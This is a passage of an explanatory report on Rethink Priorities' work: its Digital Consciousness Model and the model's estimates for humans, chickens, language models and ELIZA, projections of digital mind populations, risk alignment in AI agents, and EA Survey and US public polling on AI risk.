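2. The computer uses those probabilities to draw at random which indicators are present. An indicator with a probability of 0.8 is present in about 80% of the draws.
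3. The indicators count as evidence for or against 20 broader features, such as intelligence, self-modelling and biological similarity. About 70 subfeatures link the two levels.
4. Each stance treats some of the features as evidence about consciousness. By Bayes' rule, the model turns a starting probability, called the prior, into a new one, called the posterior. The prior is 1/6 for every system.
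5. The model averages the posteriors of the 13 stances, giving more weight to those that a separate group of experts finds more plausible.

The strength of each piece of evidence depends on two ratings. "Support" is how much more common a feature is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones, and "demandingness" is how rare it is in unconscious ones. If a feature has the top rating on both, its presence multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45, and its absence divides them by about 10. If a feature has strong support but most unconscious systems have it too, its presence multiplies the odds by only 1.1, while its absence divides them by about 7.

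The attention schema stance shows why both ratings are necessary. On this theory, consciousness comes from an internal model of one's own attention. A conscious system would almost certainly have selective attention, so that feature gets strong support. But a system can pay attention without modeling that attention, so the feature is only weakly demanding.

The team applied the model to humans, chickens, "2024" language models and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and following a script. The "2024" label is loose, since the examples include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025.

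| System | Lowest stance | Highest stance | Weighted median | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | – | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The last figure for ELIZA looks slightly wrong. A fall from 1/6 to 0.006 multiplies the odds by about 0.03, so 0.006 may have been rounded up to 0.01 before the division.

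The evidence counted against the language models overall, but much less heavily than against ELIZA. It raised their probability on four of the 13 stances. They did best on two stances, one based on rich and complex thinking and the other on person-like behaviour. They beat chickens only on those two, while chickens scored highest where having a body or being a living organism matters most. ELIZA did badly even on the person-like stance, so a little human-sounding conversation is not enough to score well there.

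### Why the prior matters

Shiller and colleagues say it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see, and they do not claim it is correct.

The final probability depends heavily on the prior. Suppose, as an invented example, that the evidence halves the odds that a system is conscious, which is close to the result for language models. A prior of 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5, would fall to odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%. A prior of 1/2 would fall to about 33%, and a prior of 1/100 to about 0.5%.

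The authors put more trust in the direction of each change and in the ranking of the four systems, both of which held up when they tried other priors. The multipliers in the last column of the table don't carry over exactly to other priors, because the authors calculated them from an average across stances that shifts with the prior. For example, raising the prior for humans to 1/2 gives a posterior of 0.95, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 19 instead of 28.

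In principle, the choice of prior can even change whether the evidence seems to count for or against consciousness. For example, there might be two equally weighted stances, one on which the evidence divides the odds of consciousness by 10 and one on which it multiplies them by 5. With a prior of 1/6 (about 17%), the average posterior is 26%, so the evidence seems to favour consciousness. With a prior of 1/2, the average is 46%, so the same evidence seems to count against it. Shiller and colleagues found no such reversal in their combined results, but they tested only a moderate range of priors. Vasco Grilo, the commenter who also questioned the Cross-Cause Fund, suggested trying average priors from one in a million to 99.999%.

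### Few experts and many assumptions

The model has a lot of structure for the amount of data behind it. Sixteen experts answered questions about language models, but only six of them answered every question. Two experts answered questions about chickens. The team supplied its own answers for humans and ELIZA because it considered those answers uncontroversial.

Thirteen consciousness experts, out of about 30 whom the team approached, rated the stances. Their ratings hardly affected the result, since weighting the stances equally only lowers the median for chickens from 0.49 to 0.47 and leaves the other three medians unchanged. The team cited this in reply to Grilo, who wanted the model to allow for much more uncertainty about the weights, in the discussion under the summary by arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026), *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*. The reply is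 only partly convincing. The ratings made little difference because the experts disagreed, which left their average ratings fairly even across the stances, but anyone who firmly believes a single theory would get a result between 0.02 and 0.57.

Derek Shiller replied that the team wanted something that could win broad agreement. Shiller has a favourite stance but did not try to give it more weight. That seems right for a shared framework, though it means the average may not match what any informed person believes.

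Another commenter, OscarD, thought that current theories are too weak to move anyone far from their prior. OscarD wrote that combining elaborate statistics with doubtful theories had "the feel of 'cargo cult science'", but added that this was harsher than their real opinion. The team suggested adding a sceptical stance under which every feature counts as weak evidence. That would represent the objection fairly but make the result depend even more on the prior, which nobody knows how to set.

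The model also treats pieces of evidence as independent when they often are not. If a system does well on two reasoning tests because of one underlying skill, the second result adds little, but the model counts it as further evidence. Shiller and colleagues think this matters less than it might, because related indicators usually feed into the same subfeature, which limits their combined effect. The random draws make extreme results rarer than they should be, because abilities that go together in reality may appear separately in a simulation. The two errors partly offset each other, but nobody has measured by how much. The model also handles some theories badly, such as those on which two features matter only in combination.

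Some indicators are open to dispute. One is whether the system consistently prefers certain activities, but an expert who doubts that machines can be conscious may also doubt that they can prefer anything. Experiments can provide some evidence. The AI Cognition Initiative's *Research Publications* page describes a study in which Luhan Mikaelson, Shiller and Hayley Clatterbuck offered eight language models trade-offs involving fewer resources, restricted abilities or more oversight. Of 48 combinations, 10.4% showed meaningfully coherent preferences and 54.2% showed no detectable trade-off. Asking the models about their inner lives is a poor alternative. Shiller argues that their training gives them no reason to develop introspection, and that the experiments that seem to show it have other explanations.

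### The results for humans and chickens

Shiller and colleagues' model puts the probability of human consciousness at 0.85, which looks too low. They say this is partly because the model leaves out the best evidence people have, which is their own experience. It estimates how likely a newly discovered species would be to be conscious if the indicators were all anyone knew about it. The low prior also pulls the figure down. With a prior of 0.9, human consciousness becomes virtually certain.

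They add that some important indicators may be missing, and that a low score for humans may be a reason to doubt the stance that produced it. This last point deserves more attention than the January version gives it. Everyone agrees that humans are conscious, so a stance that gives them a low score should presumably count for less in assessing chatbots, but the weights come only from the experts' plausibility ratings.

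A further explanation for chickens is that some supporters of higher-order theories, which tie consciousness to representing one's own mental states, deny that most animals are conscious. The researchers think a model of the whole field should include that view, but they say people confident that birds are conscious can give such stances little or no weight when using the model to assess AI.

The results for humans, chickens and ELIZA are a weaker test of the model than they appear, because the team's expectations about those cases could have influenced its design. Shiller has said that the team would probably have reconsidered the prior if all three results had been implausible. Grilo proposed adding human foetuses and infants at various ages. Adrià Moret, who co-authored the model, liked the idea because the evidence for them is less overwhelming than for adults.

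### Newer language models

The January results are a poor guide to the AI systems of late 2026. In August, *The Economist* published an article using the same model and indicators, but with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version of the model. Its figures are not directly comparable with the January ones, because a change in score could come from better AI systems, different expert answers or the calibration.

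Progress in AI should raise scores on some stances more than others. A model that reasons better is likely to score higher for cognitive complexity, but it is no closer to being a living organism. Putting it in control of a robot would raise its score on the stance that emphasizes having a body.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) shows the disagreement even more plainly. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind or at universities, but Arvo Muñoz Morán helped build the Digital Consciousness Model, so the two projects are not fully independent. The paper sorts theories by the level of description that matters for consciousness: behaviour, computation, physical cause and effect, the workings of an organism, or an organism together with its environment. Its results for current language models run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which level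 gets the most credence and how one reads the evidence. These figures are meant to show how sensitive the results are to assumptions, and the paper warns against treating them as an established range. It also notes that many indicators of consciousness overlap with what general intelligence requires, so on some theories more capable AI will be a stronger candidate for consciousness.

Future assessments may be harder. Shiller has warned that AI companies are becoming more secretive and quickly exploring new designs, and that AI itself may produce systems too complicated for people to understand. Any of these could leave outside experts unable to judge whether an indicator is present.

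Rethink Priorities says on a fundraising page, *AI Cognition Initiative*, that the Digital Consciousness Model "is already informing" how researchers and developers assess AI systems, but it gives no examples. The article in *The Economist* and the collaboration with DeepMind researchers are better evidence that people are paying attention, although neither shows that a developer has treated an AI system differently as a result.

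### How many digital minds?

If some AI systems turn out to matter morally, their number will matter too. In *The Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller estimated the future population of digital minds, which are AI systems with enough agency, personality and intelligence to be candidates for moral consideration. One method estimates demand by predicting how widely people will adopt such systems for particular uses. The other estimates supply, based on how many chips companies will make and how efficient those chips will be. Comparing the two is a useful check, because a large disagreement would mean that at least one set of assumptions is wrong, though both methods rest on speculative inputs.

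It is also unclear what to count as one mind, and forecasts of chip production can't settle that. Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguishes the AI model itself, a copy running on particular hardware, a single conversation, and a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. If one model serves two billion people for an hour a day each, there could be one mind if the model is what counts, about 83 million at any given moment if each active conversation counts, or two billion if each user has a separate, persistent assistant.

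Even if an AI system were conscious, that would not settle how much it matters. Grilo pointed out that a conscious AI might have little or no welfare, and Shiller agreed that nobody should plug the model's results directly into a rough cost-benefit calculation. Rethink Priorities sought about $130,000 for 2026 to study whether conscious AI systems should have individual rights, protections like those for animals, or a new legal status.

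### How much risk should an AI agent take?

The same researchers had studied how donors' attitudes to risk affect their choice of causes. They have since asked a similar question about AI agents, which act for people with little supervision. Suppose an agent can either get its user $1,000 for certain or take a 50% chance of getting them $2,500. The gamble is worth $1,250 on average, but many sensible people would prefer the $1,000. An agent that always maximises the average will serve them badly, even though it is pursuing the same goal, more money.

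Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Muñoz Morán wrote three papers on this problem, published together as *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. They examine different models of the relationship between a user and an AI agent, how far developers are responsible for what agents do, and ways of matching an agent to its user's attitude to risk. These methods include training the agent to imitate the user's choices, instructing it in a prompt and building a model of the user's preferences. An agent that matches a reckless user may endanger other people, so the researchers also look for ethical limits.

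OpenAI funded the papers, according to the *Synthetic Cognitive Systems Initiative*, an earlier website for Rethink Priorities' AI Cognition Initiative. Rethink Priorities' own researchers seem to work under a looser rule than IAPS, which refuses money from for-profit organisations to protect its independence. OpenAI has an interest in how much responsibility developers should bear, though nothing suggests that the grant influenced the papers' conclusions.

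In a later, more experimental project, the AI Cognition Initiative plans to measure how reckless AI agents are and to train them to have attitudes to risk that survive jailbreaking, where users try to talk a model out of its restrictions. It also wants to find out whether a cautious agent becomes reckless when it interacts with other agents.

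## What have its surveys found about effective altruists and the public?

Rethink Priorities' Surveys and Data Analysis team, which spent about $355,000 in 2025, studies effective altruists and the general public (mostly in the United States). Its longest-running project is the EA Survey, which asks effective altruists who they are and what they think the movement should work on. The survey is older than Rethink Priorities, and its figures on causes go back to 2015.

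### The EA Survey

Anyone who considers themselves part of the movement can take the survey. The team advertises it through newsletters, local groups and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, so respondents are self-selected. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024.

Effective altruism has no membership list, so nobody knows how many effective altruists there are or what a typical one is like. A national pollster who reaches too few young men can look up how many live in the country and give more weight to the answers of those who responded. The EA Survey team has no such figures, so it can't correct in this way for the fact that people who follow the movement closely are more likely to see the survey link and respond.

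The 2024 wave is the latest with published results. Ballan summarised the ratings, which run from no resources to "top priority", in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
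| Climate change | – | 35% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Global health was clearly the leading cause in 2015. Ratings for most causes rose until 2020 and many have fallen since, but ratings for AI risk and animal welfare have climbed steadily since the survey first included them. According to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining the movement, and 57% of those had moved away from global poverty. A change in who answers the survey could explain some of the shift between 2022 and 2024, when the number of respondents fell by more than a third, but it is less likely to explain a trend that has lasted through several surveys.

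In 2024, people who called their own engagement high or considerable rated AI risk and animal welfare higher than other respondents did. Less engaged people gave more priority to global health and climate change. When asked to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The overall averages depend on the mix of the two groups. They were 35.0% and 36.6%, which implies that about 57% of respondents were highly engaged.

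If engaged people were only 20% of the movement and each group kept its views, the averages would be about 32% for longtermist causes and 43% for near-term human ones, giving the near-term causes a clear lead instead of a near tie. The survey is therefore good evidence that engaged people favour AI work more than others do, but poor evidence of the exact share of the movement that favours it.

Rethink Priorities ran a separate survey in December 2023 and January 2024, a little over a year after FTX collapsed. Satisfaction with the community had declined, and people were becoming less involved. Their complaints included weak leadership, a lack of diversity and too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. Several of these have little to do with the fraud at FTX, so it shouldn't be blamed for the whole decline. The survey may also have understated the decline, since people who had left in disgust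 were unlikely to fill it in.

### The 2023 polls on AI

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The following month, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked 2,444 American adults about pausing certain kinds of AI research. They told respondents that some technology leaders had signed the letter, and gave the opposing view of other leaders. They estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

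YouGov, a polling company, had found between 58% and 61% support with three versions of a similar question. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording explains the gap. That is only partly convincing, because one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view and still found 60% support. The two companies' panels may also have contained different kinds of people. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the polls of 2023, listed another YouGov survey in which 49% supported "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it.

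In June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its signatories, who included prominent AI researchers and executives, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the team asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

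Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common theme among people who disagreed was that other problems deserved priority. Most did not say that AI is harmless. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of them still thought it posed other risks.

The June respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their average estimate was 26%, but half of the answers were below about 15% and the most common answer was around 1%.

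Both polls used Prolific, a website whose members answer surveys for small payments. Respondents to the June poll got about 76 cents for four minutes, and the invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI. Since Prolific's members are not a random sample of Americans, the team corrected the results. It first used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It then used the model to predict the answers of each type of person, and weighted each prediction by that type's share of the adult population.

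For example, suppose 60% of women and 40% of men support a pause, and women make up 70% of the sample. The raw result would be 54%, and the corrected result would be about 50%. The method cannot correct for everything, because people who sign up for paid surveys may differ from neighbours of the same age, income and politics. The team tested one likely difference, how often people use the internet, and including it barely changed the results.

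AI Impacts warned that Rethink Priorities "may have agendas too", which is a fair concern about an organisation that takes grants to reduce AI risk. But the published results don't look like advocacy. The April poll found less support for a pause than YouGov did, and 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse.

### Agreement, worry and rank

The newer results come from Pulse, a repeated survey of American adults about charitable giving and major causes. According to Rethink Priorities, the first wave surveyed 4,890 people between July and September 2024. The second surveyed about 5,600 between February and April 2025. A third was due later that year, but the team does not seem to have published any results from it.

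These surveys measure several things that headlines often conflate, including whether people agree with a statement presented to them. In the second wave, Rethink Priorities asked about half the sample to rate their agreement with statements from −3 to +3. The claim that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and a call to speed up AI development averaged −0.3. People who agreed with one warning about AI tended to agree with the others, including warnings about privacy and bias. The dispute between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms seems to be mainly among specialists.

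Worry in daily life is much less common than agreement, but it has grown. About 28% of adults worried at least "a fair amount" about AI's effects on their lives and society in April 2023, and 44% did by early 2025. Most of this increase came before the first wave of Pulse. A random person from the later wave has only a 51% chance of being more worried than a random person from the earlier one, counting ties as half. The same comparison between April 2023 and early 2025 gives 59%. Women and Democrats worried more than men and Republicans. The write-up is inconsistent about race, reporting more worry among white people in its summary but among non-white people in its main text.

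Public concern about AI looks even weaker when people compare it with other problems. In the April 2023 poll, only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. In the second wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities asked how strongly people supported donations to ten causes, on a scale from −3 to +3. Cancer research came first at 2.4, and AI risk and nuclear weapons came joint last at 1.1, which still means that people supported these donations on average. People can also think a problem is important without strongly supporting donations to it. Nuclear weapons were among the top four causes for importance, and the team suspects that people don't know of any charity that could help.

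Polls by others in 2026 show the same gap. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on 3,008 registered voters surveyed between late May and early June. 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. About 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% thought it was likely and included AI. "Don't care" is probably too strong, since a voter can fear AI and still care more about this year's rent. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

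### How much the wording matters

Pulse includes a small experiment on wording. Half of the people who rated the AI statements saw one that expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and invasions of privacy. The other half saw a version that favoured attention to these problems over more speculative dangers. The first version averaged 1.4 and the second 1.0. The team assigned the versions at random, so the difference must come from the text and not from who answered. But the second version adds a claim, so some people may have rated it lower because they also care about the speculative dangers.

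Comparisons between separate polls are harder to interpret. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in Elsey and Moss's poll. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. It also offered fewer possible answers and polled different people two or three months earlier, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap the description caused.

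The format of a question also affects the answers. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked them by hand. About 9% mentioned AI. When YouGov offered a list of causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI. Some people may find the idea plausible only once someone suggests it, and others may be embarrassed to raise it themselves.

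The polls may also measure opinions that people form on the spot. Eileen Yam, a pollster at Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Pew would not use a term like "algorithmic bias" in a survey of the general public. When Elsey and Moss published the April 2023 poll, they wrote that more work was needed to make sure such questions capture real attitudes, and that the team had already started a qualitative project on how people think about the questions.

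### Checking Pulse against other polls

The closest independent match to Pulse's question about worry is one that Pew asked in June 2025. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, reported that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 38% were equally concerned and excited, and 10% were more excited. Pew's 50% and Pulse's 44% are not really comparable, because the questions differ. Someone with mild doubts and no enthusiasm would be in Pew's 50% but would answer "only a little bit" in Pulse. Someone who is both thrilled and frightened would count as worried in Pulse but would not be in Pew's 50%. The trends are easier to compare, and both measures have risen, Pew's from 37% in 2021.

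Pew Research Center's more recent *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of Americans in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. That fits Pulse respondents' lukewarm reaction to speeding up AI, although judging the present pace is different from judging a proposal to change it.

Pulse's results from early 2025 may now be out of date. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical. In Pulse, adults under 25 were one of only two groups slightly in favour of speeding up AI.

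### Testing messages

The team also tests how advocates should describe their causes. For *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* (2024), it showed about 1,400 Americans either a moderate or a more controversial description of each of eight causes. The moderate description of AI risk was about making AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one mentioned human extinction. Controversial descriptions were generally less popular. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, and close to zero for climate change and pandemics.

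In another test, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions on a seven-point scale. AI safety scored 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Longtermism may have scored lowest because it is an abstract view about the future, while AI safety is something most people can picture and want. Before publishing, the team asked users of Manifold, a prediction market, to guess six of its findings, and they got four wrong.

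The scores show which names people like best when they see several side by side, but not how many people would join or donate after hearing one of them. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested messages on 1,063 people in late 2025. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This does not contradict Rethink Priorities' results, because people can approve of AI safety without wanting to campaign about extinction.

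### Who uses the results

Rethink Priorities says that most of the team's projects are private commissions for charities and other organisations, and that it often works free for groups that cannot pay. Some of its work is for leaders of the effective altruism movement. In 2024 it worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours to survey 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of these leaders. Rethink Priorities reported that the questions covered funding needs and the skills the movement lacks. A shorter version for other organisations got only seven replies.

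Funders and charities have also asked for particular questions to be included in Pulse. When Vasco Grilo asked which decisions Pulse had changed, Jamie Elsey, who analyses the data, mentioned positive feedback and wider discussion but no specific decision. Another commenter said their group had commissioned similar research in the Netherlands and moved some of its resources into raising awareness because Pulse had found that few Americans know of effective altruism.

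Private work is a reasonable way to fund a survey team, but it leaves outsiders with an incomplete picture, even of some public polls. The June 2023 poll included three more questions about AI, which the team withheld for private analysis. According to its notes on method, the poll covered AI's importance as a policy issue, but the published results contain nothing on that, so at least one of the withheld questions was probably about it.

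A client that commissions several message tests can publish only the flattering ones. There is no evidence that Rethink Priorities' clients do this, and the team has published many findings that are awkward for AI safety campaigners. But an outsider cannot tell how many similar tests exist or whether their results agreed. Someone may also have polled a question on which Rethink Priorities has published nothing.
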